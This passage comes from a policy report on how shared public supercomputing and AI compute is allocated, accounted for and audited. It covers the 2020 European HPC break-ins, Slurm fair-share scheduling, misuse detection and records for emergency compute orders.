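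Expansion also requires changes to EuroHPC's founding law. The Commission proposed an amendment in July 2025 (Council of the European Union, *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC*, 2025), and the Council adopted it in January 2026. The amendment allows EuroHPC to support "AI gigafactories", sites with around 100,000 advanced accelerators each. Private investors are supposed to pay for much of the construction, so they will probably want much of the capacity.

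Uneven national capacity is harder to fix, because the funding rule produces it. A country that can afford half of a large machine gets half of the machine's time, while researchers in a country that has paid for nothing have to compete for the Union's share. Researchers from the host country can apply for that share too, and they often have more experience with the machine. The Union could reserve some hours for countries with little capacity, but would have to turn down some better-rated proposals. Private capacity is also concentrated, and Simmons & Simmons report that the Commission is concerned about how much of it is in Frankfurt, Paris, Amsterdam and Dublin.

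Companies and academics both complain about industry's share. Companies can find academic calls slow and the requirement to publish results unattractive, while academics get less machine time whenever EuroHPC reserves more for start-ups. The 20% limit protects academics less than it appears to, because it covers only paid commercial work. If a start-up trains a model with free AI Factory time, the rules count that as innovation, even if the start-up plans to sell the model.

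## Checking how machine time is used, and the 2020 break-ins

In May 2020 intruders used stolen credentials to get into academic supercomputers across Europe, and at least a dozen machines went offline. A programme that shares out machine time has to know who is using it and for what, but when an intruder logs in as a researcher, the intruder's use is recorded under the researcher's name.

### The shutdowns of May 2020

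ARCHER, then Britain's national academic supercomputer, closed to its users on 11 May. Edinburgh staff had recently installed a pandemic modelling tool on it. Five German machines went down the same day, according to the BBC's *Europe's supercomputers hijacked by attackers for crypto mining*, and other centres followed within days. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* also reports three affected systems at Jülich, one of Germany's largest centres. The Swiss national centre, CSCS, closed external access too, but reported that the country's weather forecasts, which run on its machines, were not affected (CSCS, 2020).

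Many researchers have accounts at several centres, so intruders could use credentials stolen at one to log in at another. Paul's *Supercomputers Across Europe Targeted in Crypto-mining Attack* quotes the University of Edinburgh's finding that the intruders had misused only "a small number of user accounts".

Nobody has publicly established what the intruders wanted. The European research-computing federation EGI (2020) reported cryptocurrency-mining software, but only "in some instances". Duo's *Stolen Credentials Behind Supercomputing Attacks* found evidence of mining at some sites and none at others. Edinburgh called reports of mining on ARCHER "incorrect", according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). In LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), Dieter Kranzlmüller, director of the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich, described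 both mining and the theft of COVID-19 research as unproven theories. James Davenport, who led the University of Bath's response, suspects that the mining was camouflage. He writes in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (2026) that people outside the classified world still do not know exactly what the hack was.

The outages lasted from just over a week to a month. KIT (2020), the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, had one of the longest.

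| Centre | Closed to users | Changes to access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCHER, Edinburgh | 11 May to 21 or 22 May | Password as well as a protected key file | Duo, Paul |
| Balena, Bath | 13 to 22 May | New passwords for recent users | Davenport |
| Swiss national centre | 14 May to about 27 May | Unspecified security measures | CSCS |
| KIT, Karlsruhe | Mid-May to mid-June | One-time codes, by August | KIT |
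| LRZ, near Munich | Mid-May to at least 1 June | New credentials; logins from 8 am to 6 pm only | LRZ |

The centres disagreed about the safest way to log in. Göttingen's computing centre, GWDG, stopped accepting passwords and required key files stored on the user's own computer (*Disabling of SSH Login with Password on Login Servers*, 2020). KIT instead stopped accepting key files, which cut off research software that logged in automatically. By August KIT had added a one-time code, which users enter at most once an hour. Automated programs could skip the code, but only to run a single command that staff had approved.

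Some British research software engineers wondered whether a second login step was "overkill". HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) record the argument that it stops an intruder from moving between centres, and American centres already used it widely. RWTH Aachen (2023) escaped the attacks but still cited them nearly three years later when explaining its two-step login.

Centres also had no good way to warn each other. According to Davenport, Jülich's warning reached ARCHER through the German and British offices of Cray, a supercomputer manufacturer. Universities without a regional machine heard even less. A reserve like the one the US government planned in 2021 would link machines from many more owners, so it would need a better way to pass on warnings.

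### What a shared cluster records

Many academic clusters use a scheduler called Slurm, which can record every job and every step within a job, according to *Accounting and Resource Limits* in the manual from its developer, SchedMD. According to a manual page hosted by Arch Linux, Slurm files these records by user, cluster, partition (a section of the cluster) and account, which usually means a project. The operator can use the start time, the end time and the number of accelerators to calculate the GPU-hours to charge.

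Some centres count all computing use in one unit. Arizona State University counts an A100 GPU as 25 processor cores and every four gigabytes of memory as one core. ASU Research Computing's *Slurm Fairshare Score* gives the example of a job that uses one core, four gigabytes and one A100 for four hours. It counts as 108 core-hours (27 × 4), nearly all of them for the GPU.

GPU-hours measure the GPU time a team reserved, which other teams could not use. Utilisation measures how much of that time the GPUs were working. The usual figure tends to overstate this because it counts a GPU as busy whenever it is running anything, even if most of the chip is idle.

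All these records are useful only if the operator knows who each user is. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) allows each person one identity and forbids sharing it. Project leaders must check the people they add and remove those who leave. The records also have to stay reliable after a break-in. A warning that British centres circulated in 2020 mentioned what was "probably a toolkit for manipulating log files", so an operator should copy its logs to a separate system that the cluster's own administrators cannot change.

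### How fair-share scheduling works

Usage records also help decide who goes next. Under fair-share, a group's place in the queue falls as its recent use exceeds its share. SchedMD's *Classic Fairshare Algorithm* gives the basic formula:

score = 2^(−use/share)

Here "use" is the group's fraction of all recent computing on the machine, and "share" is the fraction it is entitled to. A group with a 10% share would score as follows:

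| Recent use | Use ÷ share | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.06 |

A score of 0.5 means the group has used exactly its share. The scheduler gives past use less weight over time, at a rate the centre sets. At Arizona State, that weight halves every week. If the group at 20% stopped running jobs and other groups used all the time it freed, its recent use would fall to 10% after a week and its score would recover to 0.5.

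A refined version of the formula also counts use by colleagues on the same account. In SchedMD's example, a user with a 5% share who has never run a job scores only 0.125, because a colleague has already used 25% of the machine. Since 2019, Slurm has defaulted to a different method, described in SchedMD's *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm*. This method divides each group's share by its use, so the group at 20% gets 0.5, and then ranks the groups. Everyone in a higher-ranked group goes ahead of everyone in a lower-ranked one.

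Fair-share prevents one group from monopolising a busy machine, but it does not cap anyone's use. If nobody else is waiting, a group with a score of 0.06 can start its job immediately. The formula also does not depend on what a job is for. An intruder's jobs would lower the score of the group whose account was stolen, and that group might be the first to notice.

### Four questions for an auditor

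"Was the machine time well used?" is really several questions, and a project can pass on one and fail on another.

| Question | Records | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did reviewers make the award fairly? | Proposals, reviews, conflicts of interest | The programme and its funder | A changed award |
| Did the team use its hours? | Job records and utilisation | The resource provider and, for large awards, the review panel | Loss of unused hours, smaller awards later |
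| Did the use match the approved purpose? | The proposal, compared with the jobs | The resource provider and the project leader | Suspended or closed accounts |
| Did results follow? | Progress reports, final reports, publications | The programme and its funder | Second instalment or renewal refused |

**Fair awards.** ACCESS does not let panel members review or hear the discussion of requests from their own institution, former students, advisers or recent collaborators. Members with a large request of their own cannot attend any of the meeting. These rules are sensible, but outsiders cannot check how well they work. ACCESS publishes the leader, institution, title and abstract of each successful project, but proposals and reviews are confidential, though NSF can see them. An outside auditor can therefore count each university's successful projects but not calculate its success rate. According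 to NSF's *Advanced Cyberinfrastructure Coordination Ecosystem*, NSF also made measurement a separate service under independent management, so the people who choose projects do not also measure how the system performs.

Suppose a team is awarded 100,000 GPU-hours, uses 92,000 and forfeits the other 8,000. At 35% utilisation, its accelerators are busy for 32,200 of the GPU-hours used and idle for 59,800. At October's rental price for a B200, the idle time would be worth about $360,000.

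This team looks excellent if the auditor counts only the GPU-hours it used. But if better software doubled its utilisation to 70%, it could do the same work in half those GPU-hours, 46,000, and leave the rest for others. The auditor should ask why the chips were idle before calling this waste. If slow storage held up the work, the centre is at fault, but a researcher who reserves eight GPUs to edit code interactively is wasting them.

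Penalties for underuse can make this worse. Under ACCESS's rules, leaving many hours unused can reduce a team's next large award, so a team that finishes early has a reason to run pointless jobs. ACCESS lets teams explain underuse in their progress reports, and reviewers ought to accept "we needed fewer hours than we expected" as a good explanation.

ACCESS users may use the machines only for work consistent with their approved project, and not for financial gain. Resource providers and project leaders can suspend anyone who breaks these rules. NLR, a US national laboratory, has a more detailed scale of penalties for users who exhaust shared resources or get round controls despite warnings. Under its *Inappropriate Use Policy*, staff respond to a first incident by contacting the user and helping to fix the problem. After a second, they involve the user's manager or sponsor, and after a third,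 the user loses access for at least a month. Staff can stop a job at once if it is seriously disrupting other people's work.

A serious case may also put the researcher's grant at risk. NSF's *Award Administration Disputes and Misconduct* explains how NSF can suspend or terminate funding. NSF reports terminations to a government-wide integrity system after the recipient has had a chance to use the review procedures.

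**Results.** ACCESS requires a final report on every project, and EuroHPC requires one within three months of the project's end, according to IZUM's *EuroHPC access*, the user guide for a Slovenian machine. It is hard to decide what counts as a result. NSF suggests that NAIRR could track patents, start-ups and the percentage of papers at leading AI conferences that acknowledge its machines. These are easy to count, but many of the papers might have been written without the machines, and an experiment that shows an idea does not work may produce no paper. NSF may pay for a separate evaluator, which would help because an operator has an interest in finding that its own programme succeeded.

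### Inferring what a job is doing

Comparing every job with its proposal by hand would take too long on a busy cluster. An operator could instead try to infer a job's type from measurements it already collects, without opening the user's files.

Electrical power is the simplest of these signals. When many accelerators train a large model in lockstep, their power use and network traffic tend to rise and fall with each step. A finished model answering questions draws more power when more people are using it. Cryptocurrency mining tends to keep the processors constantly busy but sends little over the network. Hardware counters, which record events such as memory reads and types of arithmetic, can help distinguish jobs that draw similar amounts of power. A classifier, a program that sorts jobs into types, can learn these patterns from jobs that staff have already labelled.

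The 2020 break-ins are a reason for caution about using power consumption to detect misuse. Kranzlmüller said LRZ would "notice immediately" if power consumption suddenly rose, but he also dated the first hacks to the beginning of the year, months before the shutdown. Either the intruders used little power or the monitoring was less sensitive than he thought. Cryptocurrency mining on a machine that is already full may not raise total power use much, since other jobs would have used the same processors.

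New chips and software also change the patterns, so a classifier that works well on one cluster may do badly on another, or on the same cluster after an upgrade. A bigger limitation is that a job's type does not reveal its purpose. A university group training a medical model and a start-up using an academic award to train a commercial product could produce identical measurements, and even a perfect classifier would identify both jobs only as model training.

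Misuse is also rare, which makes accuracy figures misleading. If 10 jobs in 10,000 break the rules, a detector that catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag about 200 legitimate jobs and only 9 or 10 that break the rules.

- It correctly flags 9.5 bad jobs on average (10 × 0.95).
- It wrongly flags about 200 legitimate jobs (9,990 × 0.02).
- About 1 flag in 22 is therefore right (9.5 out of 209).

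This detector classifies 98% of jobs correctly, but one that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time. To make half its flags correct while still catching 95% of bad jobs, the operator would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%.

An operator that suspended every flagged user would mostly punish innocent people. The detector is still useful for choosing which jobs to look at, because staff would check 209 instead of 10,000. A quick comparison with the project description could then clear most of them. If that step cleared 95% of the legitimate jobs and kept 95% of the bad ones, staff would have about 19 left to investigate, nearly half of them bad. This works only if the second check relies on different evidence, because a second power-based detector would probably flag the same unusual but legitimate experiments as the first.

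### What public auditors have examined

Public auditors have mostly examined how agencies manage and pay for shared computers, rather than the individual jobs run on them. The most useful American example is the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA's High-End Computing Capabilities* (2024). According to TechSpot, the audit found NASA's supercomputers "oversubscribed and overburdened", with teams requesting more time than the machines could supply and missions often running late as a result. One scientist was responsible for both of the agency's computing facilities on top of other duties, according to a passage from the audit quoted in NASA Watch's *OIG*.

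Some NASA teams had become reluctant to use the shared machines, and others had bought their own, which created security risks. ExecutiveGov's *Inspector General Flags Organization & Management Issues in NASA High-End Computing Capabilities* reports that the auditors called for a strategy for allocating machine time and an inventory of the agency's computing equipment. A government would probably struggle to list everyone else's computers in an emergency, given that a single agency needed auditors to tell it to list its own.

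The European Court of Auditors reports each year on whether the accounts of joint EU bodies such as EuroHPC are reliable and their transactions legal. The European Parliament uses the findings when it decides whether to approve the year's spending. These audits would catch an illegal payment for a supercomputer, but not necessarily an award of machine time that nobody used. The reports also come late. *Publication of the final accounts for the financial year 2024* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) announced EuroHPC's accounts that November, almost eleven months after the financial year ended.

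The Court has also examined EU support for AI more broadly and, according to Visser in *Investing in AI*, criticised the Commission for inadequate monitoring and poor use of research results. EuroHPC's headline figure, reported by Wood (2025) in *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*, is about 145 million node-hours awarded to 2,334 projects, an average of roughly 62,000 each. The figure doesn't show how much of that time the projects used. Nodes also differ greatly between machines, and some have no accelerators, so converting the total into GPU-hours requires knowing which machines the projects received time on.

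Britain's National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, does not appear to have reported on how projects use the AI Research Resource. The main evidence comes from consultants the government hired. Their work may be sound, but the department that runs the machines chose them.

### Inspection and research confidentiality

An auditor may have to read a job's code and data to be certain what it does. Researchers have good reasons to object. They may be working with patients' records, or fear that a rival will publish their idea first. Staff at a university computing centre may work alongside that rival. Companies that use British or European public machines may have trade secrets to protect.

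These objections are weaker for ordinary job records. An operator can't run the machine without knowing who used 50,000 GPU-hours, and ACCESS users agree to logging for accounting, monitoring and security. ACCESS also supports only research intended for publication, so most of its users need secrecy only for a limited time. But a competitor can still learn something from a log that shows a sudden large run a month before a conference deadline, and project names can disclose more.

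A reasonable compromise is to collect job records and utilisation for everyone, and to open files only when there is specific evidence against a project. A flag from the example detector would not be enough, since about 21 of 22 flags would be wrong. The inspector should meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as a reviewer, and the centre should record what the inspector opened and why. For medical data, it may be better to ask the team to demonstrate the job on made-up records.

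This compromise would miss some misuse. A start-up could easily pass off its commercial model as open research unless somebody compared its later products with its proposal. But such misuse would probably only use up some machine time, while routinely searching everyone's work could drive honest researchers away from the shared machines.

### What records an emergency order would need

An auditor checking an emergency order needs to know about the users who lost capacity as well as the job that replaced theirs. A cluster's normal accounts show who ran what, but they do not show why the government needed the machine or what would otherwise have run on it. For an American rated order, an auditor would need at least these records:

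- the estimate behind the request, in GPU-hours, and the reason the work needed a connected cluster
- a copy of the cluster's schedule and customer commitments from just before the order, including free capacity
- the name of each displaced customer, the capacity it lost, and how the supplier chose it
- hourly records of the accelerators the government reserved and how busy they were
- the time when the government finished and the time when customers got their capacity back.

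In the earlier example, the Defense Department ordered 20,000 accelerators for 90 days, and ordinary customers lost 32.4 million GPU-hours. Suppose the hourly records showed that the department's jobs occupied only 12,000 accelerators on average. The department would have left 17.3 million GPU-hours unused, more than half of what the customers lost. The records would be good but not conclusive evidence that it had requested more than it needed, which the regulation forbids. An epidemic model, for example, might need all 20,000 accelerators at once for a few days each week.

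The list of displaced customers would also help show whether the supplier had used the order as an excuse to drop unprofitable contracts. Section 707 does not protect a supplier that does this, but a customer would find it very hard to prove without a copy of the earlier schedule.

The Commerce Department's priority regulation, 15 C.F.R. part 700, already requires companies to keep accurate records of the transactions it covers for at least three years. Under that rule, a company could still keep the order and the invoice but let its scheduler overwrite the hourly data, so the agency should specify in the order which machine records to save.

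Some of the government's jobs would be secret, but an auditor with a security clearance could still compare the hours reserved with the hours used, mostly without knowing what the jobs calculated. The public could see the totals later. The agency and the supplier both have reasons to make the order look necessary and efficient, so an independent body should receive copies of the records while the order is in force.
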